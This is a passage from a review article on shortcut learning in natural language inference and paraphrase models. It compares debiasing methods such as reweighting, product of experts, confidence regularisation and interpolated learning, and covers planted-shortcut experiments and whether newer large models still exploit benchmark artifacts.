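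The contrast is sharper in paraphrase identification, where a model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The pairs in the challenge set, PAWS, have nearly the same words, but most are not duplicates.

| Method | Quora duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 19.8% |

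On Quora, confidence regularisation lost accuracy on the original data and fixed only a small part of the shortcut problem. Utama and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of unbiased examples. The shortcut-only model was correct with more than 80% confidence on 53% of the Quora training examples, compared with 12% for MultiNLI, so many of the flattened targets were nearly uniform. Discarded training signal is therefore a plausible cause of the accuracy loss on MultiNLI, but keeping every example does not remove the trade-off when most fit the shortcut.

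### Effects on other test sets

A method aimed at one shortcut can make a model worse at something else. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), a second paper from the *HypoNLI* group, tested this. The researchers trained BERT-base on MultiNLI to rely less on word overlap, hypothesis-only clues or sentence length, and chose settings without using the challenge sets. Each pair of figures gives accuracy with reweighting first and product of experts second, as the median of three runs.

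| Test set | Ordinary | Against overlap | Against hypothesis clues | Against length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 / 71.0 | 65.7 / 63.8 | 56.9 / 59.5 |
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | 70.9 / 71.4 | 72.6 / 71.8 | 72.6 / 72.3 |
| Misleading hypothesis patterns | 73.9 | 70.6 / 70.1 | 74.7 / 73.0 | 75.2 / 73.3 |
| Average of four other datasets | 58.0 | 56.8 / 56.6 | 57.5 / 56.7 | 57.9 / 57.5 |
| MultiNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 / 82.8 | 84.3 / 83.3 | 80.3 / 80.9 |

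Training against word overlap raised accuracy on HANS by 5.4 to 7.2 points but lowered it on the datasets in the next three rows. The largest drop, 3.8 points, represents only about 14 answers, because that set has about 370 examples. The drops on the other datasets are also small, at 1.2 to 1.4 points, but they appear with both methods. The improvement on HANS is therefore not evidence that the model became more robust in general.

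The results for sentence length are worse. Accuracy fell by 4 to 7 points on HANS and by about 3 on MultiNLI, and rose by at most half a point on a test designed around mismatched lengths. This is hard to explain as the result of discarding useful training signal. The length-only model scored 41.3%, about six points better than always choosing the most common label, so it should have given most examples fairly similar weights.

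Training against all three shortcuts at once did not solve the problem. Multiplying the three weights for each example left HANS accuracy at 54.6%, and multiplying all the models' probabilities left it at 61.5%. Combining the predictions of three separately reweighted models worked better, with 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MultiNLI, but the comparison is uneven because it sets three models against one. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had more success with only two shortcuts, overlap and hypothesis clues.

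Results also differ on whether removing one shortcut helps with another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that training against hypothesis clues lowered HANS accuracy from 61.9% to about 60.5%. Scores from He and colleagues imply a rise from 51.6% to 67.0%, though their unusually low starting point makes the size of that gain doubtful.

### Methods for unknown shortcuts

All these methods require someone to identify the shortcut first. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) replaced the hand-built shortcut-only model with a BERT model trained for three passes on only 2,000 MultiNLI examples, expecting it to learn mostly surface patterns from so little training. They then used its predictions in the same three losses and chose the settings without using any challenge set.

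| Method | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Reweighting | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| Product of experts | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 83.9% | 67.7% |

The HANS gains are about as large as when the shortcut is known, but reweighting and product of experts lose more accuracy on MultiNLI. Utama and colleagues think that the briefly trained model detects several shortcuts at once, so the main model learns less from a larger share of the data. To reduce the drop in accuracy, they gradually weakened the briefly trained model's influence during training. For product of experts, this recovered 1.2 points on MultiNLI but lowered HANS accuracy by 1.7 points.

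On the Quora data, they tried weakening the influence to zero by the end of training, and performance on PAWS fell back to that of the ordinary model. The model thus learns the shortcut from the same examples it learns the task from, even late in training, which limits how much signal a method can safely restore.

Confidence regularisation transferred better when it targeted unknown shortcuts than when it targeted word overlap. The word-overlap version changed accuracy by +1.2 points on SICK, +1.4 on SciTail, −0.5 on RTE (an older inference dataset) and −0.6 on the GLUE diagnostic set. The version for unknown shortcuts gained 3.0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 points on the same datasets. Apart from the 3.0-point gain on SICK, these changes are small.

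### Two methods from 2025

Two later methods also keep the full loss on every training example. The first, from Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, penalises a model when hiding likely shortcut words changes its prediction. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary BERT model and find the three tokens in each example that contribute most to its prediction.
2. Train a small classifier on the encodings of those three tokens. The more confident it is about an example, the more likely the method is to mask them.
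3. Train the main model with the loss L = L_task + λ · JSD(p_original, p_masked).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For MultiNLI, λ is 1.5. The most influential words may be the ones that carry the meaning, such as "excellent" in a film review, so Li and colleagues mask them only some of the time. Always masking them gave worse results on both MultiNLI and HANS.

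With this method, accuracy stayed at 84.5% on MultiNLI and rose from 62.4% to 68.6% on HANS. That fits the claim that a model can avoid losing accuracy by learning from every example, although Li and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs. Confidence regularisation had already reached 69.1% on HANS five years earlier with a known shortcut. Li and colleagues compare their method with the lower scores from the unknown-shortcut versions, which is reasonable because their method needs no list of shortcuts, but this makes the progress since 2020 look larger.

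The second method, interpolated learning, blends representations. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first use a very small BERT model to divide the training data into examples it gets right and examples it gets wrong. When the main model trains on an example i from the first group, the method mixes in the representation of a random example j from the second group with the same label:

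z = (1 − λ) · f(x_i) + λ · f(x_j), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5.

The entailed pair about the smiling lawyer might get a representation that is 70% its own and 30% that of an entailed pair with little word overlap. The example's label and weight stay the same, but word overlap becomes a less reliable clue.

Korakakis and colleagues compared several methods on BERT-base over five runs:

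| Method | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 ± 0.3% | 62.4 ± 1.3% |
| Product of experts | 83.8 ± 0.7% | 69.7 ± 1.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7 ± 0.6% | 71.9 ± 1.8% |
| Mixing random pairs | 84.7 ± 0.3% | 69.3 ± 1.4% |
| Interpolated learning | 84.6 ± 0.5% | 75.6 ± 0.7% |

These results again support Utama and colleagues. Product of experts lost about a point on MultiNLI, while the methods that keep learning from every example lost 0.3 points or less. Mixup, which mixes random pairs of examples, does not target a shortcut, yet it did about as well on HANS as product of experts. Like the result from copying a teacher, this suggests that general regularisation accounts for part of the reported HANS gains.

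Interpolated learning also raised the scores of models trained on MultiNLI from 68.7% to 71.5% on test data from other sources. Word overlap was no easier to detect in these models' representations than in those of models trained the ordinary way.

One of the paper's other experiments is hard to believe, however. After Korakakis and colleagues added 5% label noise to the training data, ordinary BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI dropped from 84.9% to 41.8%. Noise at that level should not do so much damage, so an independent replication of the main result would be valuable.

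Some debiased BERT-base models now score above 70% on HANS, although a survey of shortcut learning observed that they stayed below that level. As early as 2020, Liu and colleagues reached 71.0% with product of experts, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reached 72.0% after tuning on HANS. Interpolated learning has since reached 75.6%. Guessing scores 50%, so a model would get 75.6% if it solved about half of the examples and guessed on the rest. Ordinary BERT's score is equivalent to solving a quarter.

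## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Nobody can list every artifact in a real dataset or be certain which ones a model uses, so it is hard to tell what a debiased model relies on once it stops using a known shortcut. Some researchers therefore plant a shortcut themselves. They then know which examples contain it and how often it predicts the correct label, and they can change it in the test data without changing anything else. Asael and colleagues, for example, put one of three tokens, each standing for a label, at the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis. They measured reliance on the tokens by comparing accuracy on two copies of the test data, one with tokens that matched the labels as often as in training and one with random tokens.

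Planted shortcuts also show how little an ordinary test score can reveal. Utama and colleagues trained models on versions of MultiNLI in which 60% to 90% of the examples fitted a planted shortcut:

| Training examples that fit the shortcut | Original test data | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 78.5% |
| 70% | 83.9% | 92.8% | 75.5% |
| 80% | 83.7% | 95.3% | 70.4% |
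| 90% | 83.6% | 97.1% | 61.7% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy fell by 17 points on examples where the shortcut was wrong, but by only half a point on the original test data.

### A letter that marks every true pair

Belinkov and colleagues planted a shortcut in their letter-matching task, where a premise entails a hypothesis if both start with the same letter. In the training data, they added the letter "c" to every entailed hypothesis:

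| Premise | Hypothesis in training | Hypothesis in testing | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ac | a | Yes |
| b | bc | b | Yes |
| a | b | b | No |
| b | a | a | No |

The training and test sets each had 1,000 examples, all copies of these four pairs. An ordinary model learned to look for "c". Since "c" never appeared in the test data, the model predicted "not entailed" every time and scored 50%.

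With an adversarial classifier, the result depended on the two strength settings, α and β. When β was 1 or less, the model still scored 50%, even with α as high as 5. When β was 3.5 or more, it scored 100% at every value of α. All these models fitted the training data perfectly, so training accuracy did not show which rule they had learned.

In their main experiments on SNLI, Belinkov and colleagues used strengths of at most 1, which had no effect on the artificial task. They suggest that this task needed higher strengths because it is so clear-cut. The model was also tiny, so the strengths may not be comparable.

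The task is unusually favourable to adversarial training. The letter "c" has no meaning, and the rest of the hypothesis contains no information about the label, so the encoder can discard "c" without losing anything useful. Discarding "nobody" in SNLI would lose useful information, because the word is part of what the hypothesis means.

Even so, the result suggests that gradient reversal may have an advantage over reweighting and ensemble methods. He et al. planted a similar shortcut in SNLI by starting each hypothesis with the name of a label, as in "entailment and". When this label was always right in training and random in testing, every method they tried did no better than guessing. Reweighting, for instance, fails because a shortcut-only model that has learned the prefix gets every training example right with full confidence, so every example has a weight of zero. Gradient reversal does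 not need counterexamples in the same way, and it succeeded on the letter task although "c" was always right in training. But four pairs of letters are weak evidence that it would work on real sentences.

### Filtering points in concentric circles

Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on points arranged in concentric circles, where a point's label depends on which circle it is on. No straight line can separate the two classes, but a non-linear classifier can. They then gave each point extra features. For 75% of the points in each class, these features came from a distribution specific to that class, so a linear classifier could predict the label from them. For the other 25%, the features were random noise.

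They repeated this with the circles at four distances from each other. The table shows accuracy before and after filtering:

| Separation | Linear classifier | Non-linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.5% → 50.7% | 97.0% → 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% → 52.4% | 89.9% → 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% → 53.1% | 87.6% → 77.8% |
| 0.4 | 75.4% → 53.4% | 83.8% → 70.7% |

The linear classifier fell almost to chance, so AFLite had removed most of what made the planted features useful. Its design nearly guarantees this, because AFLite uses linear classifiers to decide which examples to remove. The non-linear classifier could still do the task but lost 6 to 13 points. Some of that loss is to be expected, since the planted features had helped it too.

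Le Bras and colleagues report only these before-and-after scores, so the experiment does not show whether training on filtered data improves accuracy on data points without the planted features.

The dataset with the widest separation also included some biased points that were deliberately mislabelled, and AFLite removed most of them. On SNLI, by contrast, filtering tends to keep mislabelled examples. The results may differ because the planted features matched the wrong labels, which would make those points easy to predict.

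### Switching to a hidden shortcut

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two shortcuts at once and debiased BERT against only one of them. They used six tasks, three with pairs of number sequences and three with pairs of sentences:

| Task | What the model must decide |
|---|---|
| Greater number | Is the first number of one sequence greater than that of the other? |
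| Sums | Do the first five numbers of one sequence have a greater sum than those of the other? |
| Divisibility | Is the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence divisible by 7, 11 or 13? |
| Word meaning | Are two words synonyms or antonyms? |
| Logic | Does a statement with "and" and "or" follow from a list of names? |
| Commonsense | Does a pronoun refer to the person named? |

In the word-meaning task, a typical premise is "What the group hate most is the sickness", and the hypothesis replaces "sickness" with "illness". For the targeted shortcut, the researchers changed "hate" to "like" in some entailed pairs and to "love" in some of the others. For the hidden shortcut, they began each sentence with "What we think" or "What we believe", so that the two openings matched in entailed pairs and differed in the rest. The other tasks similarly have one shortcut based on a single word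 or number and another based on a match between the two inputs.

They applied reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation, and gave each method exact information about the targeted shortcut. They then measured how often the model's answer matched the one each shortcut suggested. A model that ignores a shortcut should match it about 50% of the time. The table shows averages over five runs for ordinary training and reweighting. The last column gives accuracy on examples with neither shortcut.

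| Task | Agrees with targeted shortcut | Agrees with hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 98.6% → 50.1% | 53.4% → 59.0% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Sums | 97.8% → 49.9% | 60.6% → 90.4% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Divisibility | 97.9% → 50.1% | 68.7% → 99.5% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Word meaning | 90.2% → 48.6% | 75.0% → 99.9% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logic | 84.7% → 49.2% | 63.7% → 90.4% | 100.0% → 99.7% |
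| Commonsense | 92.4% → 47.4% | 72.7% → 100.0% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

Reweighting ended the model's reliance on the targeted shortcut in all six tasks, but made its predictions agree more often with the hidden one. On the commonsense task, BERT followed the hidden shortcut whenever it was present, and its accuracy was still at chance when it was absent. Product of experts also raised agreement with the hidden shortcut in every task. With confidence regularisation, agreement rose in three tasks and fell in three, although Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent.

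A challenge set could easily fail to reveal this problem. On commonsense examples where the targeted shortcut is wrong, a model that follows it 92.4% of the time would score about 8%, and one that follows it 47.4% of the time would score about 53%. The 45-point gain would look like progress, although the model has not learned the task. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same criticism of the usual evaluations of these methods, which confirm only that a model avoids the shortcuts researchers already know about.

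The accuracy column can also leave out a real benefit. On the greater-number task, ordinary BERT had learned to compare the numbers but still followed the targeted shortcut almost every time it appeared. Reweighting stopped this and barely increased reliance on the hidden shortcut. The debiased model should therefore do much better when the targeted shortcut gives the wrong answer, but the accuracy column doesn't reflect this because the test contains no shortcuts.

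### A new habit or a lost counterweight

Agreement with the hidden shortcut can rise even if the model learns nothing new about it. Suppose ordinary BERT follows the targeted shortcut whenever it is present and the hidden one otherwise. If half of the examples contain the targeted shortcut, BERT would agree with the hidden one 75% of the time, close to the 72.7% measured on the commonsense task. If debiasing then removed the targeted shortcut's influence, agreement would rise to 100%.

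In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) works out this effect for a simple linear model. A feature that matches the label with probability ρ in training gets a weight of log(ρ / (1 − ρ)). The model answers correctly if the features pointing to the right answer outweigh those pointing to the wrong one.

For example, suppose the real feature is right 80% of the time in training, shortcut A 85% and shortcut B 90%. Their weights are about 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2. The table shows the totals for test examples on which the real feature is right. A positive total means a correct answer.

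| Test examples | Uses both shortcuts | A removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right, B wrong | 1.4 + 1.7 − 2.2 = 0.9 | 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8 | 1.4 |
| A wrong, B right | 1.4 − 1.7 + 2.2 = 1.9 | 1.4 + 2.2 = 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Both wrong | 1.4 − 1.7 − 2.2 = −2.5 | 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8 | 1.4 |

Removing A leaves the weight on B unchanged, but the model now fails where B is wrong because A no longer compensates for it. Alavi proves that removing a shortcut in this model can lower accuracy on some groups of examples but never on the worst group.

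Experiments with images gave similar results. Alavi put photos of birds on land or water backgrounds and added a watermark to some of them, so both the background and the watermark predicted the type of bird. Training on images with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. But accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when the training images varied both features.

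This suggests that partial debiasing can be worthwhile even if some errors become more common. But the proof covers a linear model trained on examples in which editing has made the shortcut random. Ravichander and colleagues tested methods that leave the examples unedited, and BERT is not linear, so the proof's guarantee for the worst group does not apply to their experiments.

### When the model can learn the task

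Ravichander and colleagues also asked whether a model would learn the task if debiasing dealt with every shortcut in the data. They planted only the targeted shortcut and again measured accuracy on examples without it:

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 86.7% | 95.5% | 95.2% | 79.6% |
| Sums | 85.3% | 83.2% | 69.8% | 79.0% |
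| Divisibility | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| Word meaning | 72.1% | 68.4% | 70.7% | 65.8% |
| Logic | 99.9% | 90.0% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Commonsense | 50.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 50.0% |

Reweighting and product of experts worked well on the greater-number task. On the divisibility and commonsense tasks, BERT stayed near 50% regardless of method. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing can help if a model can learn the task but uses a shortcut instead, and that it cannot give the model an ability it lacks.

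The table supports the second half of this conclusion better than the first. BERT could at least partly learn four of the tasks, and accuracy rose in only two of the twelve comparisons with ordinary training on those tasks. Even the gain on the greater-number task is uncertain, because ordinary BERT scored 94.5% on it in the experiment with two shortcuts. But as before, these scores don't measure any benefit on examples where the shortcut is wrong.

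The failure on the commonsense task does not establish a general limit either, because BERT had only 2,080 training examples and RoBERTa-large had already scored 86% on similar pronoun questions after training on WinoGrande. The failure on COPA is different because RoBERTa performed well on that task until adversarial training reduced its performance.

### Frequent shortcuts and noisy labels

On the word-meaning task, Ravichander and colleagues also varied the data and added a comparison with filtering, which here meant deleting every training example that contained the targeted shortcut. As these examples became more frequent, filtering lost more accuracy than any other method because it left fewer examples to train on. The full training set has 2,808 examples, so if 80% contain the shortcut, only about 560 remain.

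With more training data, models trained with reweighting or product of experts got better at ignoring the targeted shortcut. As the researchers added more wrong labels, models trained normally or with confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted shortcut, while models trained with the other methods relied more on the hidden one. Models trained with filtering relied most on the hidden shortcut.

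These datasets each contain at most two shortcuts, and the correlations are artificial. Ravichander and colleagues repeated part of the work with DeBERTa-large on the three sentence tasks and found similar behaviour, but did not test gradient reversal. Belinkov and colleagues' letter task has only one shortcut, so it cannot show whether adversarial training makes a model switch to another.

Models also show signs of switching from one shortcut to another in real data. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT to rely less on word overlap, its accuracy fell slightly on examples with misleading hypothesis clues.

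### Planted shortcuts in larger models

Later studies have planted shortcuts in larger language models, but usually one at a time, so they don't settle whether models switch from one shortcut to another. They show that a model can stop using an ability it already has. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) added a marker to every negative film review in a training set. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, scored about 88% on a balanced test set before training on these reviews and 51% afterwards. Shrinking the changes that training had made to the weights brought accuracy back to 87%.

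In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. The researchers added an opinion to each solution, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In training, one opinion accompanied 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones. The researchers reversed these shares in testing. In another task, the models decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, with the person's gender as the shortcut.

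The table shows the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Training and testing | Maths, opinion | Biographies, gender |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Trained with the shortcut | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Same model, averaged over edited inputs | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Trained on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

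In the biographies task, training on the planted correlation caused most of the drop in performance. In the maths task, the models already followed the stated opinion before fine-tuning, so the planted shortcut is not the main cause of the low score. The third row shows the results of changing the opinion or gender in each test input to every possible value and averaging the model's answers. This recovered much of the lost performance without retraining, but it requires knowing what the shortcut is.

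In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) use the same knowledge, but during training. They trained Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which every mention of ambience went with a high rating, and reversed the pattern in testing. When the training prompts included an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience, and the test prompts did not, the model kept most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost. Vague instructions worked less well, and instructions that named the wrong feature worked much worse.

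A planted shortcut does not always reduce the accuracy of larger models. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data where either 10% or 90% of the examples had an irrelevant pattern, such as a date in every correct answer. Raising the share to 90% often reduced accuracy, but in some maths tasks accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The 70-billion-parameter model may have been more robust than the smaller ones, but the results were inconclusive.

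## Whether larger pretrained models still rely on the artifacts

A better pretrained model might offer the robustness that debiasing aims for without lowering accuracy on the original test data. Models from the past few years give some evidence on this, but they differ from older ones in size, pretraining data and training method, so it is hard to tell which change caused any improvement.

BERT-base and RoBERTa-base are similar in size, which makes them one of the closer comparisons. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that RoBERTa-base scored about 20 points higher than BERT-base on HANS, a larger gain than most debiasing methods achieved with BERT. RoBERTa-base also scores about three points higher on MultiNLI, so robustness and accuracy rose together in this case.

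### Scores of successive models

Researchers built the filtered benchmarks to be hard for the models of the time, and they did not stay hard for long. Schwartz and Stanovsky list the first reported scores and those that larger, fine-tuned models reached within a year or two:

| Benchmark | First score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | 47% | 93% |
| Abductive NLI | 69% | 92% |
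| WinoGrande | 79% | 90% |

They describe this as an arms race in which stricter filters lead to larger models, which then learn subtler correlations. But the scores would look the same if larger models had become better at commonsense reasoning instead.

More recent models usually answer from a prompt, without fine-tuning on the benchmark, and their scores depend heavily on how they are asked. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025), Qwen 2.5 32B scored 92% on HellaSwag when it chose from a list of endings, and 84% when its answer was taken to be the ending it gave the highest probability. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 78% across ten prompted models, some of them fairly weak. On WinoGrande, Google reports 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B, but *WinoWhat* reports 66%.

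Adversarial NLI has stayed difficult for longer. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found no model above 70%. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) report that Qwen3.8-27B averages 75.2% over the three rounds and Grok 4.7 averages 77.9%.

The change on HANS is larger. In *UNMASK*, BERT-base trained on MultiNLI scores 52.4% overall, and 9.5% on non-entailed examples where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested GPT-4, without fine-tuning, on the same three kinds of overlap as HANS. Its six scores ranged from 73.5% to 100% and averaged about 90%. However, it scored only 54.3% on a test aimed at a different shortcut, negation, compared with 85.6% on the standard data.

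### What could explain the higher scores

A newer model could score higher because it is better at the task, its pretraining data included the test questions, or it uses artifacts that the filter missed. A model that is only prompted has had less chance to learn a benchmark's artifacts, since it never trained on the benchmark's examples. That could raise its score on HANS but should lower it on the original test data, where the artifacts help.

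Results on Adversarial NLI suggest that larger models are better at inference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier on the dataset and got 42% to 43%, so clues in the hypothesis offer little help. RoBERTa-large averages 56.1% after training on several NLI datasets, including Adversarial NLI. Qwen3.8-27B scores 19 points higher when prompted without fine-tuning. Neither simple hypothesis clues nor the lack of fine-tuning can easily explain the gap, though Qwen's training data are not public and could include the test questions.

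### Training on only a few examples

Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest replacing large-scale fine-tuning with prompts or a few training examples. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba and colleagues tested whether this stops a model from using artifacts. They put a blank between the premise and hypothesis of each NLI example and had RoBERTa-large fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Filling blanks resembles RoBERTa's pretraining, so they could train the model on just 16 examples per label.

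After training on 48 MultiNLI examples, the model got 98.7% of the entailed HANS examples right and 7.4% of the non-entailed ones. With the words in both sentences shuffled, the scores were still about 91% and 9%, so word order had little influence on its answers.

For SNLI, we can compare these results with those of Le Bras and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa-large on the full dataset. The table shows accuracy on non-entailed HANS examples:

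| HANS category | 48 SNLI examples | All of SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 57.0% | 88.4% |
| Subsequence | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| Constituent | 17.6% | 21.7% |

The two groups trained the model differently, and the results vary a lot between runs. Still, there is no sign that less fine-tuning made the model more robust. The model could hardly have learned to rely on word overlap from 48 examples. This reliance more likely came from pretraining or from the prompt, where "yes" naturally links two similar sentences.

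Kavumba and colleagues also looked for clues in the hypothesis alone. They trained RoBERTa on hypotheses and split each test set according to whether most of the resulting models answered correctly. For COPA, they used the existing easy and hard subsets, plus a second split based on whether models could still find the right answer after its words had been shuffled. The COPA results below are for 100 training examples:

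| Test set | With clues | Without clues |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2% | 67.1% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 69.5% | 38.6% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 72.0% | 41.5% |
| COPA, clues in the answers | 84.6% | 80.0% |
| COPA, shuffled answers | 87.9% | 54.2% |

The MultiNLI split is doubtful. The hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 90.1%, while simpler classifiers score about 54%. On SNLI, RoBERTa beat the simpler classifier by only five points. RoBERTa-large normally scores 90% when it sees both sentences, so the premise may have been in the input by mistake. If so, the examples "without clues" are the tenth of the test set that a model given both sentences gets wrong, and many of them are probably difficult or mislabelled.

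The results with shuffled COPA answers are also hard to interpret, because the answers keep all their original words and a model could often choose correctly by understanding those words. The questions it gets wrong may just be harder.

The split based on COPA's answers is more informative. The gap between easy and hard questions was 1.7 points after training on eight examples and 4.6 after 100. This weakly supports the idea that less fine-tuning protects a model from artifacts specific to one dataset, even if it does not help with word overlap.

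### HellaSwag without the question

Chizhov and colleagues removed the context from HellaSwag questions and left only the four endings. They tested ten models, eight of them with between one and two billion parameters. The table shows the results for the two larger ones, calculated from their rounded figures:

| Model and method | With context | Without context | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, highest probability | 84% | 62% | 71% |
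| Qwen 2.5 32B, choice from a list | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B, highest probability | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| OLMo 2 32B, choice from a list | 86% | 50% | 50% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the endings alone contain strong clues to the answer. All ten models got the same 18% of questions right without the context. One reason is that many of the wrong endings, which an early GPT model wrote, are poor. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 validation questions and found implausible wrong endings in 85% of them. One example is a recommendation of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car.

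On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same without the context. Chizhov and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the question text is not decisive in about that share of cases. A model that scores 92% with the context and 70% without it must answer at least 62% of the questions correctly both times, even if it always uses the context when it is given. The context also raised accuracy by 22 to 36 points in the table, so these models did use it.

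Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the result, because a model recalling the official answers would not repeat wrong ones. When scored by probability, Qwen got 15% of the questions wrong both with and without the context, and for most of these it gave the same wrong answer each time.

Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the choices alone and then guess the missing question. They counted a question as having a shortcut only if the models found the right answer but guessed a different question. By this stricter definition, 31% of the HellaSwag questions they sampled had a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the choices, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut.

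When given the complete HellaSwag questions, the ten prompted models averaged 74% on those with a shortcut and 79% on the rest. If shortcuts were the main source of their high scores, one would expect the first figure to be higher.

Models can also answer correctly by inferring the missing question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions when it saw only the answer choices. When models tried to infer the question, they guessed it correctly in 83% of the cases where they chose the right answer and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one.

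### WinoGrande in different words

Models are less able to answer WinoGrande from the options alone. In tests by Chizhov and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B scored 58.9% with the sentence and 49.8% without it, while random guessing would give 50%. The two options are usually names or nouns, so they offer little to exploit. This does not rule out artifacts in the sentence itself.

*WinoWhat* tests for these artifacts by rewording the validation questions so that the blank comes last. Every model did worse on the reworded questions, with Llama 2 70B dropping from 78% to 70% and Gemma 2 9B from 74% to 68%. Exact copies of the questions in the pretraining data do not seem to be the reason. The paper found none in the data used for the Pythia models and only 22 in the data used for the first Llama models. Those Llama models did not score significantly higher on the 22 questions. Rewording also lowered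 Llama 2 70B's score from 79% to 70% on a sample of 100 test questions whose answers had never been public.

However, the scoring method changed along with the wording. For the original questions, *WinoWhat* fills the blank with each option and compares how probable the rest of the sentence is. In the reworded questions nothing follows the blank, so it compares the probabilities of the options themselves. The drop could come from the new scoring method, the loss of artifacts, or both.

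### Memorised text or surviving clues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the most direct test of whether recent models rely on memory or artifacts. They deleted words from NLI examples and measured how much of a model's performance remained. If s is accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, the share it keeps is

R = 100 · (s_changed − c) / (s_original − c).

OLMo 3 32B, for example, scores 89.3% on MultiNLI, or 56 points above chance. Without nouns it keeps 70% of that margin, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%. The table gives results for some of the models:

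| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | Kept without nouns | Adversarial NLI accuracy | Kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

All the models except Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned before answering, kept far more of their performance on MultiNLI. The prompted models were not fine-tuned on MultiNLI for this test, but they could answer many of its questions without the nouns.

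Deleting words also made some models favour a single answer. With nouns removed from the MultiNLI examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87% of them the same label, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for such preferences where they had the models' answer scores. A similar preference could explain the below-chance hypothesis-only scores in *SEA-NLI*.

To test for memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo's public pretraining data for the premises. When words were missing, accuracy did not hold up better on examples whose premise was in the data. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, and these went in both directions. The search covered data for an earlier version of OLMo and found only exact copies, so it could have missed some premises the model had seen.

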